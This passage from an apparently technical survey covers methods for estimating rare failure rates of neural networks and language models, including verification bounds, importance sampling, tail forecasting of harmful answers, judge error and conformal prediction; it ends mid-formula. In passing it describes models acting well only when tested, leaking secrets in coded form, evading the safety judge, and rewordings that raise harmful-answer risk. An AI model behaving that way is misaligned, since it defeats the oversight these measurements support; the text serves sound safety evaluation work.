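The exact values come from an earlier program that determines the outcome for the entire input set. Using sixty times as much computing narrowed the bounds by a factor of 2.6 to 7. A million plain random samples would take seconds and estimate the first probability to within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence, so for probabilities of this size the extra computing provides certainty rather than precision.

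Exact failure probabilities will probably remain slow to compute. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proved that calculating the share of failing inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Counting solutions is usually harder than deciding whether one exists. The paper's approximate method took about four hours per ACAS Xu network to produce confidence intervals averaging 2.83%.

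Running time rises steeply with the number of inputs. On a set of problems about income and census data, Boetius and colleagues' program handled up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but did not finish within an hour with eight. Increasing the number of neurons to 10,000 made little difference to the running time, but the larger networks were no better at the task and may have had decision boundaries as simple as those of the smaller ones.

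In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to choose better places to cut the boxes. They draw sample inputs, fit a regression tree that separates those likely to pass from those likely to fail, and use its branches as the new boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. The samples only guide the cutting, and a verifier still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so the bounds remain certain.

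On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, this method gave intervals between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide in at most six and a half minutes. A basic branch-and-bound program did not finish on any of them within two hours. That program always cuts the longest side of a box. Boetius and colleagues normally choose the side by expected improvement, so the comparison is not with the best version of their method. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the computation their method needs still grows with dimension.

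None of these experiments was designed to reach failure probabilities as low as one in a billion. Li and colleagues replace the unbounded Gaussian with a large box that holds, for example, 99.999% of its probability. If the inputs outside that box are not checked, the upper bound on the failure probability is at least 1 in 100,000. The upper bound reaches zero only if the boxes cover every input and the program proves all of them safe, which is exhaustive verification.

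### Testing boxes by sampling

In branch and bound, proving that a whole box is safe takes the most computation. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) replace this proof with random tests in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them pass, it lists the box as safe, and if all of them fail, it lists the box as unsafe. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

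The guarantee follows from the same formula as for a clean test run. If more than 0.5% of a box fails, the chance that 3,500 draws all pass is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. By the union bound, the chance of wrongly accepting any box in 40,000 such tests is below 0.1%. So, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of every listed box is unsafe. A second guarantee is that the list covers most of the safe inputs, provided these form boxes that are large compared with the minimum size.

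On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the input set in 0.4 seconds. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute, and its boxes covered 64.7% of the set, compared with the 67.6% that plain sampling estimated to be safe. Plain sampling took 0.6 seconds, so ε-ProVe is unnecessary when only the total is needed. But ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are, so engineers can retrain the network on the rest.

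Methods that bound the failure probability with certainty can now give tighter upper bounds than ε-ProVe. For the three ACAS Xu networks above, Boetius and colleagues obtained upper estimates of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52% from ε-ProVe in 20 to 65 seconds. In two of the three cases, their own program gave a tighter, guaranteed upper bound within 10 seconds. ε-ProVe's allowance of 0.5% per box is also too large to support claims about very rare failures. Reducing it to one in a billion at the same confidence would take about 17.5 billion draws for every box.

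### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

*RoMA* does not need to observe failures because it fits a curve to the network's confidence scores. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes it as a tool for regulators, describes the steps. The program makes random changes to one input, up to a set size, and records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong class for each changed version. It then uses the Anderson-Darling test to measure how well the recorded values fit a normal distribution. If the fit is poor, it rescales the values with a power transformation and tests them again. Once the values fit, it uses the normal curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong class would exceed a chosen threshold.

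Fitting a normal curve to the recorded values can produce a very small probability from a small sample. If the threshold lies six standard deviations above the mean, the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion, even if no recorded value came near the threshold.

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared the results with exact counts. The two differed by at most 1% on the models for which the exact count finished within 24 hours. Levy and Perl present this as agreement on ACAS Xu, but in the original experiment the exact count timed out on the ACAS Xu benchmarks for the property in the table above. The agreement was therefore confirmed only on smaller models. A margin of 1% is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare failures, since an estimate of zero is within one percentage point of every probability below 1%.

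The assumption of normality is hardest to check in the tail of the distribution, where the failures lie. A goodness-of-fit test compares the curve with the observed values, nearly all of which lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Suppose that one change in a million makes the network behave differently and fail. A sample of 1,000 changes would have a 99.9% chance of containing no such change. Its values could then fit a normal curve closely, and the estimate of one in a billion would be a thousand times too low.

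If the values fail the test even after rescaling, Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee is lost. The estimate may still be close. For typing errors in the input to a language model, it came within 0.17 percentage points of an exhaustive count. They suggest either narrowing the range of allowed changes until the values pass the test, which gives a certificate for fewer conditions, or counting exhaustively, which is rarely feasible.

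An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs of one class and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average. For n inputs, the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Levy and Perl set a target of one in a billion in their example of an emergency braking system. Limiting the error to that size with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimate for each image were exact.

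## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare harmful output

A language model adds a second source of chance to these estimates. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. Chat services usually draw each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one.

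There are therefore two probabilities to estimate. One is the chance that a prompt drawn from some distribution leads to a failure. The other is the chance that a random answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. The failure rate in use is the second probability averaged over the prompts that users send.

The same overall rate of harmful answers can come from different risks. Suppose that one answer in a million is harmful. Every prompt could carry a one-in-a-million risk, or one prompt in a million could always fail while the rest never do. Users who each ask one question can expect the same number of failures either way. But in the first case, anyone who submits a prompt 1,000 times has about one chance in 1,000 of getting a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. In the second case, repeating a prompt doesn't change the result, so an attacker has to find a prompt that fails.

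### Why text is hard for rare-event methods

Multilevel splitting, described in the previous section, moves from one input to a nearby one with a slightly higher score. A pixel's value can change by 1%, but a token can only be replaced with another token, which may change the meaning of the whole prompt, so often no series of small improvements leads from a harmless prompt to a harmful one.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties that arise when a model's answers are random. One is the enormous number of possible answers. GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences. Another is that a half-written answer has no obvious score, since it may be clear only once an agent has finished whether it deleted important data. The ideal score would be the probability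 that the answer will end in failure, given the tokens so far, but calculating it means summing over every possible continuation. Before the first token, this score equals the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

Long answers make importance sampling unstable, just as large images do, because the weight of an answer is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability only 10% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

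### Finding the prompt or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a model would choose a particular token next when given a random prompt. They kept the setting simple, using transformers with one, two and four layers, greedy decoding, and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently from lists such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

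Two of their methods are forms of importance sampling. One treats each position separately and raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to make the target more likely. The other runs a Metropolis-Hastings chain that replaces one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that make the target more likely only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because a larger model's output depends more on such combinations.

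The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, much as *RoMA* does with an image classifier's confidence. It barely improved on guessing the same value for every token. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the final activations for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. It can make 4.3 billion synthetic cases from 65,536 prompts, but they are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

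Importance sampling performed best in this comparison, but it has to find at least some prompts that produce the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to the input. No search would find a prompt that produces a given code, but anyone can calculate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope that extrapolation could one day expose a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, since searching for the prompt that triggers bad behaviour might also fail.

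### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of discrete text by applying splitting to the activations. In the models of Wu and Hilton, the final activations are 512 numbers that can change in small steps. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest alternative, and the event occurs when that lead reaches zero. Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, and the chains then sample from that distribution at increasingly high scores.

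The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution that real prompts produce. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, most visibly for prompts made of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tail. Running the chains longer would not improve the fit.

Their comparison also shows that the best method depends on which errors matter. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on all three models. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Importance sampling often found no failing prompt and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with such zeros by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but that requires the true probabilities,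 which a tester does not know in practice.

An estimate that errs on the high side is safer for someone who must show that a failure is rarer than some limit. But both comparisons concern a single next token rather than harmful text, and as Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one token could simply filter it out.

### An artificial distribution of prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that works on full-size models and needs only their answers. RareTrap starts with 200 independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed transformation turns them into 40 points in the space where a second model, the surrogate, represents its vocabulary. RareTrap replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. Splitting can then change the 200 numbers in small steps,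 even though the prompt can only change by whole tokens.

In these tests, an answer fails if it is at least 20,000 tokens long or repeats itself almost endlessly. Both failures waste computing power, and both have a natural score for how close an answer comes to failing. For example, an answer of 2,000 tokens is closer to the threshold than one of 200. The experiments do not cover harmful content, which has no such ready-made score.

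Every model tested produced such failures. With prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts it received. The estimated failure rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, which suggests that they were quite unlike ordinary requests.

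The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. This table gives the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens for four of the models:

| Model tested | Prompts from its own vocabulary | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For the Nemotron model, the choice of surrogate changes the estimate by a factor of 59. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results controlled reference measures and warn against treating them as failure rates in deployment. The method can still compare models on the same prompts, or the same model before and after a repair, if the surrogate is held fixed. But the ranking may change with the surrogate. In the table, Mistral 7B looks far safer than GPT-OSS-20B in one column and less safe in the other.

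Most of these failures are also common enough for plain sampling to find. The estimate of 0.39% for Qwen3-14B took 2,800 runs, and the same number of plain runs would have found about 11 failures. Splitting helps more with Claude, where 3,700 plain runs would have found about one failure. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against plain sampling and found good agreement, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

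### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study the answers that models generate at random to a fixed prompt. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and added no jailbreaks, the tricks attackers use to get around a model's training. Five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

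| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figure of 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a one in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of being counted. The table shows that sampling one answer per request, as many safety tests do, misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer, and it can also rank models wrongly. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more.

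Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a proposal, which is a version of the same model altered internally to make harmful answers more likely. The judge marks these answers, and the tester reweights the harmful ones to estimate the original model's rate.

A stronger alteration produces more failures but moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights less stable. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose the altered version that should give the steadiest estimates. With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would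 contain no failure 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed by more when the behaviour was rarer.

If one of 10,000 plainly sampled answers is harmful, the estimated rate is one in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which is too small for 10,000 plain samples to confirm or refute. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot apply it to a model available only as an online service.

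### Events as rare as one in a billion

To check much smaller probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate. One such event is the word "Sorceress" appearing in the 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, including that word. Adding up the word's probability at each step of a randomly generated text, and stopping once the word appears, gives an estimate that is correct on average. Texts that never contain the word still contribute to the estimate, so a moderate number of texts can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

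The estimation method does not use this shortcut. It trains a proposal by adjusting the model's weights in small steps to make the event more common, while penalizing departures from the original model. During training, the program raises the penalty if a few answers start to dominate the importance weights and lowers it if these weights are nearly equal. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates are far too low.

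The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. For single words on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling needed about 92 million texts of 50 tokens to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. The trained proposal needed about 1,100, and it reduced computation by a factor of more than 800 even when training was included. On Gemma-2, the trained proposal needed about 1,400 texts of ten tokens, compared with 135 million for plain sampling.

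The gains were much smaller for events that involve several words. The method reduced total computing by a factor of at most 35 when three given words had to appear in a set order, and at most 11 when they could appear in any order. For the most common of the ordered events, which had a probability of 0.26%, training the proposal made the method use about 59 times more computing than plain sampling.

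Single words are also an unusually favourable case because the training target is obvious, namely a higher probability of that word. A harmful plan spread over several paragraphs has no such obvious target. Yang and colleagues suggest training on a step that the harmful event requires. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then destroying data, the step could be issuing a delete command. Preliminary experiments suggest that the method can still work when the training target differs from the event, although the errors grow with the difference.

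### When a failure can happen in several ways

The proposal has to cover every important way the event can happen. Suppose a model can reveal a secret in plain words, with probability one in 100 million, or in a coded form, with probability one in a million. A proposal that makes only the plain version common will estimate that version's probability accurately. But if it produces the coded version no more often than the original model does, 1,000 draws will miss the coded version more than 99.9% of the time, and the estimate of the total probability will then be about 100 times too low.

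Nothing in the sample reveals the error, because the observed failures can have almost equal weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stability measure cannot rule out failures that the sample missed. If the coded version did appear once in the 1,000 draws, the estimate would jump to about one in 1,000.

Chains that explore whole texts can also miss failures. Yang and colleagues tried such a method, developed by Dorman and colleagues, and gave it 38% more computing than their own method used. Dorman's method was accurate for moderately rare words but never produced any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

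A tester can reduce the danger by building several proposals from different kinds of failure and comparing the results. Agreement among the results is reassuring only to the extent that the proposals would miss different failures.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer may be able to test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk at that larger scale. For each test query, they estimate the probability that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones in a sample grow as the sample does, and the forecast extends this growth to the number of queries expected after release.

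The extension relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. They convert each probability to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores the Gumbel pattern gives a straight line:

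ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then solve S(ψ) = 1/n for ψ to get the score that one query in n exceeds, and use it as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

On the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of p by a constant. Suppose one test query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the line predicts a risk of 10^−2.67, or one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the test set. If the 10⁻⁴ value had been 10^−4.5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 340.

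Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. To keep the cost down, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word within it. An error of one in this table means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and the last column is for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

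| Quantity forecast | Average error of the Gumbel forecast | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but too rough to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

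In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for the key word anywhere in them. The average error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17, but many of these risks were already large in the test set, which leaves less room for error. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

The forecast relies on the straight line also holding for queries that nobody has tested. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest follow the Gumbel pattern. A test set of 1,000 queries would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of the trick, and in that case the ten highest scores would contain no evidence of it. Among 90,000 deployed queries, about nine would use the trick. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because testing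 further would have required millions of queries. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which fails once attackers adapt to the model.

### A question in other words

Small changes to a request's wording can matter more than any error in the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was 1.3 in 10 million for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 28% for its riskiest rewording, about two million times higher. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often.

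So even a perfect estimate for one prompt may be nearly useless as an estimate for the question behind it. If users choose among those 26 wordings equally often, the average risk is at least 1%, because the worst wording alone contributes 28% divided by 26. This holds whether the original wording has a risk of one in a million or one in a billion. The average risk in practice depends on how often real users choose a risky wording, which a list of machine-written rewordings doesn't show.

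Risk estimates for many wordings can still be combined to make a useful forecast. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues calculated F from a random 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows only that the forecast extends to new wordings of familiar questions, and new subjects would be a harder test. OpenAI's replay of real conversations, covered in a later section, uses prompts that users wrote, but too few to measure the rarest failures.

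### How accurate the judge has to be

Every estimate of how often a model gives harmful answers depends on a program, called the judge, that classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. When harm is rare, nearly every answer is harmless, so even a very low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real failures. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it still estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers.

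False alarms could also inflate the number of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000. If the judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers at random, it would mark 63% of requests as dangerous even for a perfectly safe model. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the 74% found for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, so random false alarms can occur in at most about two in 100,000 of its answers. The rate for Llama could be higher only if its harmless answers were harder to assess than Olmo's.

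The standard is difficult to meet for rarer events. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in a million requires about three million harmless answers with no false alarms, each checked by someone more reliable than the judge. Having people read only the flagged answers takes less work and removes the false alarms they recognise, but it doesn't catch the harmful answers that the judge misses.

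If the judge misses a random half of all harmful answers, the estimate is half the true value, which is a small error when the probability is known only to within a factor of ten. The error is much worse when the judge misses an entire kind of harm, such as subtle flaws in computer programs, because that kind then adds nothing to the estimate, however many answers the tester samples. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

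## Conformal prediction and its use to bound a network's outputs

A failure probability describes a network's behaviour over many inputs, but an operator acting on one prediction also wants to know how far off it might be. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, such as an interval around a predicted number or a short list of labels for a picture. The set misses the true answer with probability at most α, the miscoverage rate.

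### From past errors to a threshold

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled data out of training and uses it for calibration:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits an input. For a predicted number, this can be the distance between the prediction and the answer.
2. Calculate the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
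3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the doctor uses a neural network for the prediction, has 99 earlier patients for calibration, and sets α to 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the network's 99 errors on those patients. If that error is 4 mmHg and the network predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 8 to 16 mmHg.

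For a classifier, one simple score is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to a label. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A picture that the network rates as 50% husky, 30% malamute and 10% Samoyed gets the set "husky or malamute". A poor network produces larger sets, but they cover the true answer just as often.

### The rank argument

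The proof of coverage needs only exchangeability. Suppose first that the n calibration scores and the new case's score are all different. Under exchangeability, every ordering of these n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank. Let k be ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

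The coverage in the blood-pressure example is exactly 90%. Lindemann and colleagues point out that, in general, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) when the scores vary continuously.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the network and the number of inputs do not matter. It fails if the calibration cases differ systematically from the new case. This happens when a developer calibrates on the training data, because networks usually make smaller errors on cases they were trained on. The inputs may also change after calibration. A later section covers this problem and weighted versions of the method.

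Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every possible label of every new input, or 1,000 times per ImageNet picture. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, first rule out unlikely labels with a fast conformal predictor that has a miscoverage rate of 0.5%. They then refit a simple classifier for each remaining label, at a miscoverage rate of α − 0.5%. By the union bound, the combined procedure misses the true label with probability at most α. It adds about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet picture.

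### Coverage after calibration

The 90% in the doctor's guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new patients. Once the doctor has calibrated, the threshold is fixed, and its true coverage may be higher or lower than 90%. For independent cases with continuous scores, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which is the distribution of the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

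With 99 patients, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. It has about a 6% chance of being below 85%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu warn that users who ask for 90% may see such shortfalls in practice. With 9,999 patients, the standard deviation would fall to 0.003. A doctor with only 99 patients can use the 95th smallest error as the threshold instead of the 90th, which gives coverage of at least 90% with 97% confidence. This version of the guarantee has the same form as the certificates in earlier sections, with a limit on the miss rate and a separate probability δ of an unlucky calibration sample.

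Very low miscoverage rates need a lot of data. If α is below 1/(n + 1), step 3 requires a score beyond the largest one available, and the only valid output is the set of all possible answers. A miscoverage rate of one in a million therefore takes at least 999,999 calibration points. Even then, the rate holds only on average over calibration samples. The threshold is the largest score in the sample, and there is a 37% chance that new scores will exceed it more often than once in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995,731 points, which is also the number of failure-free tests needed for a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence.

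### Groups and individuals

Coverage is also marginal, meaning it is an average over all the inputs that might arrive. A rule with 99.9% coverage may fail every time on a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of inputs. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's prediction intervals could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

A stronger guarantee would cover each individual input with probability 1 − α. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no informative method can give this guarantee for every distribution. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, the prediction interval would have infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

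The reason is that calibration data can't rule out exceptions in regions they are unlikely to include. Any input x can be surrounded by a region so improbable that the data almost certainly include nothing from it. If the true answer inside this region were changed to some number y and everything outside it stayed the same, the data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would return the same interval at x. Under the guarantee, that interval must contain y with a probability of about 1 − α or more. But y could be any number, so the interval has to be infinitely long on average. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), similar results limit what anyone can infer about the mean or median answer for a given input.

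Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at 99.5% coverage. If the intervals missed more than 5% of a group that size, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. They proved that no distribution-free method that meets the requirement can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, the intervals must extend 2.81 standard deviations either side of the prediction, instead of the 1.96 needed for 95% coverage overall. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a thousandth of patients raises this to 4.06.

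The difficulty is in guaranteeing coverage for every possible group. If engineers name the groups in advance, for example by age and sex, they can calibrate each one separately and get the full guarantee within it, provided they have enough data from each. For 99.9% coverage in a group that makes up 0.1% of inputs, they need at least 999 cases from that group, which would take an ordinary random sample of about a million inputs.

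Barber and colleagues also give a method for groups of similar inputs, such as all those within some distance of a given point. For each new input, it takes the highest threshold among all sufficiently large groups that contain the input. The guarantee always holds, but the intervals are useful only if the family of groups is simple, as measured by its VC dimension, compared with the number of data points n. For groups shaped like balls, the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is the number of values in each input. If d is at least 2n + 1, the intervals can be no better than those of the crude method. ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values each, so the method offers no gain with 75,263 or fewer data points. The size of d has no effect on marginal coverage, but it matters when the guarantee has to hold locally.

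### Bounding an average loss

A prediction set either contains the true answer or misses it, but in many tasks some errors are worse than others. A program that outlines tumours in scans may miss 2% of a tumour or all of it. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to bound the expected loss instead of the chance of a miss.

The user defines a loss between 0 and a maximum B, and a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it increases. The loss must never rise when λ does. In the tumour example, the loss could be the share of the tumour outside the outline, and a higher λ would draw a larger outline. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

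(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If λ were chosen using the new case's actual loss in place of B, the choice would treat all n + 1 cases alike. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss would then equal the expected average loss over all n + 1 cases, which is at most α. Because the actual loss never exceeds B, the real rule gives the same λ or a more cautious one, which cannot increase the loss.

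With 99 scans, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 9/99, or about 9.1%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses and again gives the 90th smallest score. The guarantee still covers only the average, so an expected loss of 10% could mean missing a tenth of every tumour or missing one tumour in ten completely.

### Scoring a violation

Verification can use the same procedure without true answers. The certifier draws N inputs from P and uses the property function s(x) as the score. With probability at least 1 − α, the threshold is then an upper bound on s(x) for the next input drawn from P. If the threshold is below zero, the next input satisfies the property with at least that probability. Exchangeability holds here because a computer draws all the inputs independently from P.

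Control engineers already had a similar method, scenario optimization. An engineer who wants a design to work in nearly all circumstances samples N random scenarios, discards the k worst, and finds the best design for the rest. A theorem by Campi and Garatti then bounds the probability that the design fails in a new scenario. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proved that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario optimization problem whose only unknown is the smallest number at least as large as every remaining score. If the engineer discards the ⌊(N + 1)α − 1⌋ largest scores, the solution is exactly the conformal threshold. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, the engineer discards nine, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Lin and Bansal believe their proof is the first to link the two fields this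 way.

In their verification method, k is the number of sampled inputs that violate the property. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

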